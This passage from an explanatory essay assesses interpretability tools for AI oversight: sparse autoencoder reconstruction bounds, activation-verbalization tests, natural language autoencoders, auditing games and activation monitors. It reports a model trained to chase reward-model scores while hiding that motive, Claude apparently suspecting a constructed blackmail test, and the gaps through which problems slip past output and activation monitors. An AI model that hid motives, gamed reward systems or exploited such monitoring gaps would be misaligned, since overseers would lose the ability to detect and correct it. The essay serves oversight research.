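The five PhD students who tried Kerrigan and colleagues' tool noticed some of these problems. All of them did research on interpreting or explaining machine learning. They spent 30 minutes exploring a model that sorts news articles by topic. They generally liked the tool, but some doubted the quality of its features and found that their own test sentences did not always activate a feature as expected. They also wanted to read whole articles, because a short excerpt often didn't show whether the model had made a mistake or the article had the wrong label. They were more cautious than the data scientists in 2020, who were too trusting, though five specialists trying a new tool may be unusually critical.

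### What a reconstruction leaves out

Even if every feature had the right name, the features together might not contain everything the model uses. The rebuilt activation *x̂* usually differs from the original, and the missing part has no name. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, measured how much this matters by substituting the rebuilt activation for the original and letting the model continue. They proved that the original model's average prediction error is at most

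*R* + *ε* + *Δη*

Here *R* is the error of a substitute that uses only features seen in an earlier sample of text, and *ε* is the average change in error caused by the rebuilding. The last term covers new text that needs other features, where *η* is how often such text appears and *Δ* is the most it could change the error. If the total is low, the features preserve much of what the model needs to predict text.

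Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtained informative limits for three models, but a limit counted as informative if it was better than the error of a predictor that treats every possible next token as equally likely, which is a very low standard for a language model. In Llama-3-8B, later layers were much easier to certify than early and middle ones, while in GPT-2 Small the layer mattered much less. An overseer therefore can't assume that a result for one layer or model applies to another.

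Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's measure is an average over ordinary text, which is reasonable for their purpose but can hide a rare flaw. For example, a model might add a security hole to one program in 10,000. If the autoencoder fails to capture whatever triggers this, the average error will hardly change, and the overseer's list of features will contain no sign of the problem. They also do not test whether the features' names are right.

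### Descriptions of activations in words

Newer tools describe an activation in sentences instead of listing features. An overseer might ask such a tool what information a model has stored about a person, for example. But the answer can be right without revealing anything about the model's internals, because the tool may infer the model's input text and answer with facts from the tool's own training.

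*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. LIT trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model's processing without further training. For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question but no activations.

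| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Neither method beat the copy that had seen only the text. The activations also contained enough information to reconstruct much of that text, and a model that answered from a reconstruction did about as well as LIT on most kinds of question. These results show that the questions were a poor test, because answering them didn't require access to a model's internals. The results leave open whether the descriptions could contain anything more than the text.

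Li and colleagues designed a test in which the model under study and the model describing it had different knowledge. The descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge. An overseer could conclude from such a description that the model under study has dangerous knowledge when only the describing model has it.

The tool would be more independent if an unrelated model wrote the descriptions, but this worked badly. LIT answered 79 percent of the currency questions correctly when one copy of Llama described another, but none when Ministral described Llama.

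Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, add a way to check descriptions of a model's activations. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a model turns an activation into text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild, so a description has to carry information about the activation. This is an improvement over a tool that only has to give plausible answers.

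The check doesn't guarantee that each sentence in a description is true. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, although they found that descriptions became more informative during training. A description could help the second copy mainly by summarising the input, and an invented detail might do little harm to the rebuild. In one of Anthropic's examples, a description mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. An overseer can catch that error by reading the text, but can't check an invented claim about the model's reasoning in the same way. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods.

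The tool's descriptions can also read like thoughts. During a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, one description was "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Claude wrote nothing like this in its answer. The psychological wording comes from the tool, so the overseer still has to find out what it corresponds to in the model.

When Anthropic compared tests with ordinary use, the tool's descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1 percent of real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on them. If the tool often invented such suspicions, they should have appeared in the conversations too. But coding problems differ from conversations in many ways, so a better comparison would use real programming work that resembles the benchmark.

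### Finding a hidden motive

The most direct evidence that interpretability tools help overseers comes from auditing games, in which researchers give a model a hidden flaw and ask others to find it. Anthropic ran one with four teams in 2025. The model had learned to aim for high scores from the automated systems that developers use in training, by doing things those systems supposedly reward. The three teams that discovered this had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies.

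The result shows that deeper access helped, but the successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, so the internals may not have made the difference. Anthropic later explained that the interpretability tools enabled auditors to win by helping them trace the model's odd behaviour back to the training data. In practice, that data may be hard to find, or no particular data may be responsible for a problem.

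Anthropic therefore used the game again in 2026 to test NLAs without giving auditors the training data. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that put chocolate in every recipe, asked for tips and had dozens of other odd habits. The auditors were AI agents this time, and they had to find the single motive behind all these habits. They succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with NLAs and in less than 3 percent without them, even when they had other interpretability tools.

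This is good evidence that the descriptions contain useful information about a model that isn't obvious from its behaviour. It is weaker evidence that they would help a human overseer. A human might miss clues that an agent finds, or might recognise an invented explanation that an agent accepts. Success was still rare. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden motive, and then an auditor that detects such motives 15 percent of the time finds nothing. Even if the auditor never accuses a sound model, the probability falls only to 8.6 percent.

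Repeating the audit ten times would give an 80 percent chance of finding the motive at least once, if the attempts were independent. But eight or nine of the reports would still miss it, and some of those might confidently describe a different motive, so the overseer would need a way to tell which report was right. The attempts also may not be independent, because audits that use the same tools on the same model may fail for the same reasons.

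### Activation monitors as a second line of defence

If models write down less of their reasoning, overseers may have to rely more on evidence from inside the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives the possible need for more internal evidence as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

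In May, Anthropic considered that NLAs used too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation. By December, according to Lindsey, Anthropic was basing monitors of deployed models on tools that translate activations into text. He adds that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

An unreliable monitor can still be worth running alongside a better one. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's outputs misses 10 percent of problems, and one that reads its activations misses 40 percent. If their misses are unrelated, only 4 percent of problems get past both. If the activation monitor catches only problems that the output monitor also catches, 10 percent still get past both. The second monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor flags a different 5 percent of sound cases, people will have to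 review 10 percent of sound cases.

The value of an activation monitor depends on how many problems it catches that the output monitor misses, and overseers can't tell that from its accuracy alone. It could add the most when a model misbehaves while its written reasoning looks harmless, but overseers have the fewest confirmed examples of such cases to test it on.

### Measuring confidence as well as success

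An overseer can find every problem and still misjudge how often a detector's flags are right. Suppose two people investigate all 585 flags from the detector at the start of this section and find the same 90 problems. Before investigating, one thought each flag had a 90 percent chance of being right, and the other thought 15 percent. They would score equally on problems found, but only the second had judged the flags' reliability accurately. If they had been too busy to investigate, the first might have shut down hundreds of sound systems.

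A standard way to measure the difference is the Brier score, which averages

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a problem and 0 for a sound case. Lower scores are better. The first overseer scores 0.69 and the second 0.13.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured both confidence and behaviour, though in lay people. After seeing each prediction, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the model had got the price right. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were 0.25 points more confident than people who saw no formula and believed the model used eight facts, but they did not follow the model more closely. The difference in confidence was not reliable in the second experiment. Someone looking only at the ratings would have missed the harm that the formula did with the three-bathroom apartment.

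The evidence doesn't settle whether interpretability tools help professional overseers judge reliability. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists trusted interpretability tools too much, but the tools in that study explained much simpler models than today's chatbots. Adebayo and colleagues asked people how strongly they would recommend a model, so the answers combine people's opinion of the model with how sure they were of it. Anthropic's figures for NLAs are success rates, which don't show whether auditors were any less confident when they were wrong.

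A better test would ask overseers, before and after they use a tool, for the probability that each of several models has a hidden flaw. Some of the models would need to have none. If every model in a game has a hidden motive, an auditor who always suspects one looks perceptive, and the game doesn't measure how often the tool would lead her to accuse a model without one.
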